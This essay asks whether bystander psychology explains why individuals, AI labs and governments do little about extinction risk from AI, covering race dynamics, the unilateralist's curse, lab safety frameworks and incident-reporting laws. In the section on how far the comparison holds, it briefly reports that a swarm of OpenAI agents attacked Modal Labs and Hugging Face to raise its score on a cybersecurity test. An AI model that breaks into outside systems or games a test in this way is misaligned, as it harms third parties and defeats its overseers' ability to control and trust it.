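In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address that September.

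The public statement made it fairly close to common knowledge that a serious person could worry about extinction. Yudkowsky had predicted that heads of major AI groups would still be writing articles against such worries when AGI was almost finished. Some have continued to do so, but three of the most important signed the statement. This fits better with Grace's suggestion that a famous scientist declaring AI a problem is more like a fire alarm than any technical advance is, because somebody else has then taken responsibility for the judgment. With a public list of signatures, many people have taken that responsibility.

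But the statement didn't say when the danger would come or what to do about it, so people who fully agreed with it could still disagree about whether to act. Yudkowsky's argument has held up well on this narrower point. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists tasks that people had once proposed as signs that AGI was near, including playing Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI can now do all of them, and none was widely taken as the signal.

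By 2026 AI had also become an issue in US election campaigns, and it is hard to believe that voters still keep quiet about it for fear of seeming odd. Concern therefore grew gradually, as Grace described, without any one event triggering it. Yudkowsky can answer that people can worry about AI without worrying about extinction, and he did write that any general panic would focus on "relatively trivial dangers". Embarrassment could still keep people from mentioning extinction while they complain about smaller dangers. The record since 2017 counts against the idea that people would stay frozen until a signal came, but it can't show whether concern is growing fast enough, which is the question Grace and Yudkowsky most need to settle.

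### Looking for the effect in attitudes to AI

The bystander explanation was already familiar by 2022, when the philosopher Stefan Schubert wrote a blog post about it, *On bystander effects regarding AI risk*. He notes that people have cited the effect as a reason for low investment in reducing the risk, and asks how much it should worry us.

In 2008, Yudkowsky complained that no one had done experimental work on the psychology of existential risk. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, extend his list of biases and suggest ways to test them. They keep both explanations for bystander apathy, that people may not realise others are worried too and that they may think of the danger as "someone else's problem". To counter diffusion of responsibility, they recommend giving individuals clear duties, for instance through liability laws that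 settle in advance who pays for which kind of catastrophe.

Roy-Stang and Davies claim only that the effect "could explain" why many people see a danger and do nothing, and they propose a survey to find out. They would ask people how large they think the risk is, whether more should be done, whether others are acting and whether they are acting themselves. They predict that, among people who see more than a 5% chance of catastrophe this century, those who think others are doing nothing will be the least likely to act.

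This prediction follows from pluralistic ignorance, in which other people's inaction discourages a person from acting. Diffusion of responsibility predicts the opposite, since a person who thinks others are handling the problem has less reason to help. If both were at work, they could cancel out and the survey would find no effect. A positive result would also be hard to interpret, because people who work on AI safety tend to know others who do. Their follow-up is a better test. It would show some participants how worried the average person is and how little that person does, then compare the number of actions they intend to take with the number intended by people who saw only facts about the risk. If learning that others are worried made people more willing to act, that would be fairly direct evidence that pluralistic ignorance affects at least their intentions.

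In his blog post *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky writes that telling people about the bystander effect seems to weaken it, probably because they realise that they may be the only ones present who know to act. But he wonders whether this would still work if everyone in a crowd had been told, since each person might then reasonably expect someone else to step forward.

### Genovese's name

Yudkowsky's chapter, his 2017 essay, Grace's reply, and the discussion of bystanders by Roy-Stang and Davies all cite only the experiments, and none mentions Genovese. The corrections to the newspaper story of 38 witnesses therefore don't affect their arguments.

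Kitty Genovese's name also appears in writing about AI products. *The AI Bystander Effect*, a blog post from May 2026, opens by saying that 38 people watched the attack and nobody called the police "until it was too late". Almost ten years earlier, the Times had added an editor's note to its original article questioning parts of that account. The post then describes an imaginary product launched by five teams. Its accuracy falls from 89% to 71% over three months, and each team can name three others that ought to fix it. The post recommends making one named person answerable for quality.

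This is a case of diffusion of responsibility, and a more natural one than extinction because the teams share an employer who can assign the job to someone. It would be just as clear without the Genovese murder. The post reports the 31% figure from the seizure experiment correctly, but Yudkowsky's chapter does not.

### Honest disagreement

The most obvious objection is that people may do little about extinction from AI because they have thought about it and believe the risk is small or that other problems matter more. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take a position of this kind in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They say they take both the short-term and long-term risks of powerful AI seriously, but they think extreme positions, whether hopeful or fearful, weaken efforts to govern it. They argue openly for focusing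 on accountability instead of AGI, rather than waiting to see how others react.

The usual reply is that the bystander effect was meant to explain only the behaviour of people who already suspect a danger. There seem to be many such people. In a 2022 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 48% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad long-term outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. But only about 17% of those invited took part, and the estimates they gave may not be beliefs they would act on.

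People who take the risk seriously can have other reasons for not working on it. One commenter on the 2017 essay, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, accepted his point about fire alarms and thought useful safety research was already under way. She said she worked on applications of AI mainly because it was the job she could do.

Yudkowsky suggests a way for people to check their own motives. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, and finds this too uncertain to act on, should imagine that everyone else gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting now feels much easier, the hesitation was about other people. The exercise is useful but a weak test, because the students in the bystander experiments denied that others had influenced them, and some may have believed their own denials.

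The same experiments also make it harder to tell honest disagreement from the bystander effect. The students who stayed in the smoke said afterwards that they had taken it for something harmless, and they may have meant it. A researcher could come to believe sincerely that AGI is no threat in the same way, after years among colleagues who seemed unconcerned. But sincere alarm could also come from years among alarmed colleagues, and Roy-Stang and Davies warn of this when they discuss herd behaviour. Because each side can explain the other's sincere view this way, the psychology doesn't help to decide between them, and they have to go back to the evidence about AI.

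## Whether AI labs and governments behave like bystanders

Some people apply the bystander effect to companies and governments as well as to individuals. They think each regulator assumes that the companies, or regulators elsewhere, are taking care of safety. Each frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI) assumes the same about governments and its rivals. As a result, nobody takes responsibility for more than a small part of the problem. If this is right, adding more labs and regulators could make things worse, because each would have more organizations to rely on.

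Some events of 2026 fit this account quite well, with lab employees asking the government to act and the government leaving much of the job to the labs. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. The AI Daily Brief (2026), in *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, saw merit in the criticism that the industry wanted Washington to stop work the industry could in theory stop itself. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and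 police yourselves."

### How far the comparison holds

The labs have noticed the danger. In summer 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier lab should act as if the incident had happened to it. These executives stated their worries publicly, so they don't fit the pattern of pluralistic ignorance, in which people keep their worries to themselves.

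It is less clear that each lab expects somebody else to deal with the danger. *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies and countries are "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier. That is closer to having no way to call the police than to thinking, as the wife in Kew Gardens did, that thirty people had already called.

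Diffusion of responsibility is more plausible between governments and labs. If an official hears that every big lab has a safety team and an auditor, they have some reason to think the problem is being handled. The accord makes this easier to assume, but it isn't evidence that any official has assumed it.

One report was enough to get help in the seizure experiment, but one lab's restraint is not enough to slow frontier AI development or make AI safe. A lab that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors without achieving its wider safety aims, according to a summary, published by Fudan University in Shanghai, of a proposal for a pause. The US government could do more because it could bind all the American labs at once, but it can't bind Chinese ones. One volunteer is still enough for some jobs, such as reporting a software flaw.

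The labs also differ from onlookers such as the students in the seizure experiment, who had not caused the seizure and did not profit from it. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Governments are closer to onlookers, but they have powers that Genovese's neighbours lacked, and many of them want their own country's companies to win.

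Finally, the labs can talk to one another, unlike the students in their separate rooms. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called in November for labs to agree on shared limits, with safeguards in place before each step up in capability. If each lab were only waiting for another to volunteer, they could settle who goes first by talking. Some of these conversations face legal obstacles, and Amodei wrote that certain kinds of coordination between companies would need government support. But months of public agreement have not produced a joint slowdown, which suggests that something other than uncertainty about who should act is holding the labs back.

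### Free riding, racing and disagreement

Free riding is one alternative explanation. A lab can use safety methods that a rival has paid to develop and then published, so it has a reason to let the rival do the work. This probably reduces spending on research that everyone can copy. It explains less about how much a lab spends to make its own models safe. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Another lab could copy the method but would still have to pay to run it on its own models.

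Safety work can also benefit the lab that publishes it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He has an obvious interest in believing it, but it is one reason a lab might not leave safety to others.

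A race dynamic is the reverse of diffusion of responsibility. Each competitor takes less care because it expects the others to press ahead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team chooses how careful to be, and a less careful team is more likely to finish first but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. They found that adding teams can increase the danger. Diffusion of responsibility also predicts more danger with more parties, so a large number of competitors is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

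Axios calls the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by pressing ahead even if its rivals hold back, so a promise to slow down means little without a penalty for breaking it. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic said that a pause would need the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. That describes an assurance game, a milder problem in which each lab would rather hold back as long as the others do. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine. If he is right, verification alone would not be enough, because a lab that knew its rivals had slowed would take the chance to get ahead.

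Governments may also disagree about what matters. The European Union has a binding AI law, while the White House chose a voluntary accord. A government that wants faster progress isn't waiting for another government to slow it down. People who take the danger very seriously disagree too. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China. Neither Amodei's refusal to halt nor Lifland's call for a pause is a bystander's hesitation.

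These explanations make different predictions about how a lab or government would respond to good news about the others:

| Explanation | What it expects of others | What it would do on learning that others are being careful |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Someone else will deal with the danger | Less |
| Free riding | Others will pay for safety work that it can use | Less, to save money |
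| Race dynamic, as the labs describe it | Others will press ahead | More, because caution would cost it less |
| Disagreement about priorities | Nothing in particular | Much the same as before |

### When one actor is too many

The comparison with bystanders assumes that the problem is too little action. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the opposite failure, the unilateralist's curse. When many parties can each take an action alone, the most optimistic one may take it even if most judge it harmful. In one of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne strain of HIV and must decide whether to publish what they know. Any one of them who thinks publishing is a good idea can do it despite the others' doubts.

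Suppose an action is harmful, and each party has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it worthwhile. If n parties decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 10% for one party, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. Darley and Latané applied the same formula to bystanders. In their seizure experiment, extra people did not improve the victim's chances, because each person became less likely to help. In the AI example, each party's chance of error stays at 10%, so every extra party makes a harmful mistake more likely.

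Honest errors of judgment are enough to cause the unilateralist's curse, even without competition or bad motives. It applies most clearly to actions that nobody can undo, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, or publishing a way to break widely used encryption. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that someone able to take such an action should give weight to the fact that others have chosen not to. This is nearly the opposite of the usual advice to bystanders, which is not to read much into other people's inaction. Both pieces of advice can be right because an unnecessary call to the police does little harm, while a published weapon design can't be taken back.

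The same few labs can have both problems. Each may leave it to the others to organise a common safety standard, and any one of them can release a dangerous model without asking the rest.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The labs' safety frameworks help to tell these explanations apart, because some contain clauses that let a lab relax its own safeguards when competitors are not careful. A lab that relied on others to keep AI safe would instead have reason to relax when they were careful.

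In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI kept the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had really changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Constantin reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI said in September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that it was still working on a framework for its newer practices, so the 2025 clause may not last. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its decision to adopt the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

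Anthropic's policy changed the most. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes a set of protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second includes the recommendation that, once models reach certain levels of capability, developers should make a convincing case that they are not adding much to the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic promises to work towards these industry-wide measures but does not commit to following them alone, although it presented some of them as its own commitments in the earlier policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

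These clauses are good evidence for a race dynamic, because a company that expected its rivals to look after safety would not need an exception for rivals who neglect it. They are weaker evidence of motive, since a company that just wanted to spend less on safety could use the same clause as an excuse. They also have little to do with free riding, because they concern the safeguards each lab puts on its own models.

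### What the labs did in late 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, quotes the passage. Amodei wrote that the main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

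Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly eight to twelve hours for each week of delay. The estimate is small because Anthropic has continued its other research, though Lifland thinks the model he used makes the figure slightly too low.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is describing how the delay hurts Anthropic and Lifland is describing how much it postpones dangerous AI. Together, their claims show why a lab in a race hesitates to slow down alone, since it gives up a good part of its lead and dangerous AI arrives only a few days later. The estimate of a few days leaves out whatever Anthropic gains in security and alignment during the six weeks, which was the reason for the delay.

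The delay counts against the bystander account, because Anthropic did not wait for anyone else to act, and against the bleakest version of the race, in which no lab ever gives up an advantage. But in Karpf's view Anthropic was ahead at the time, and a lab in the lead can be cautious more easily than one that is catching up. Amodei writes that leading a race makes it easier to move others towards better practices.

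Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect than the training delay. If Anthropic kept up the wait while AI research became automated, Lifland estimates that it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

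AI labs can also act by reporting a danger to the government. In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

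Here, the labs acted when one report could be enough, there was an obvious authority to receive it, and neither lab lost its place in the race by making it. The case is a weak test of diffusion of responsibility, since it isn't clear that either lab knew of the other's discovery when it made its report. It is better evidence on the unilateralist's curse. The labs asked the government before deciding what to reveal, so they did not leave an irreversible choice to whichever researcher was most confident. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The fact that two companies had found weaknesses independently supports this.

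### Naming who must act

The idea of a single emergency number predates the Genovese murder, though people often credit the case with helping to create 911. Britain introduced 999 in 1937, and American fire chiefs called for a single number for reporting fires in 1957. The murder drew attention to how hard it was to reach the police in New York, which may have helped the idea along. A presidential commission on crime recommended a single number for the police in 1967, and the first 911 call followed in Alabama in February 1968.

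The link between the Genovese murder and Good Samaritan laws depends on the type of law. Most of these laws protect rescuers from lawsuits, and California passed one for doctors in 1959, five years before the murder. Laws that require bystanders to help are much rarer in the United States. Vermont passed one in 1967, when lawyers were still arguing about Genovese, so it is more plausible that the murder influenced that law.

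These remedies solve different problems. An emergency number makes it obvious whom to call, and protection from lawsuits lowers the cost of helping, which is the c in the volunteer's dilemma. Neither settles who should act. Even Vermont's law applies to everyone at the scene, so each person can still hope that another will obey it first. Recent rules on AI are more specific, because they give each company a duty concerning its own models:

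| Measure | Who must act | What they must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
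| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | Duty in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and set minimum internal standards by 31 January | Voluntary |

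The three laws deal with diffusion of responsibility fairly directly. If a lab's model causes a serious incident, that lab has to report it and can't assume somebody else will. The reports can also reduce pluralistic ignorance, because regulators learn of trouble that a company might prefer to present as minor. But the deadlines and authorities differ between the laws, and an agency that receives a report could still assume another agency is following it up. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI called in September for common reporting protocols "for better collective action", which would help.

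The accord assigns responsibility inside each company. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by 31 January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). The new deadlines improve on the September text, which set no dates. But a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, because no date is set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

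None of these duties ends a race between labs. Pointing at one bystander works because one call for an ambulance is enough. A safety officer with full responsibility for a lab's models still can't slow its rivals, and her lab would fall just as far behind if she slowed it down. A lab can also report every incident on time and keep training at full speed.

A rule can change the incentive only if it binds all the competitors and lets each check that the others are obeying it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei's legislative proposals come closer to this than the accord does. They would place outside evaluators in every frontier lab, with roughly the access of an employee, and require labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more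 capable model to improve its successors.

The likely gain is still modest. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with the best model already in use. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, so if Lifland is right, a law that binds only American labs would use up that lead long before the risk became very small.
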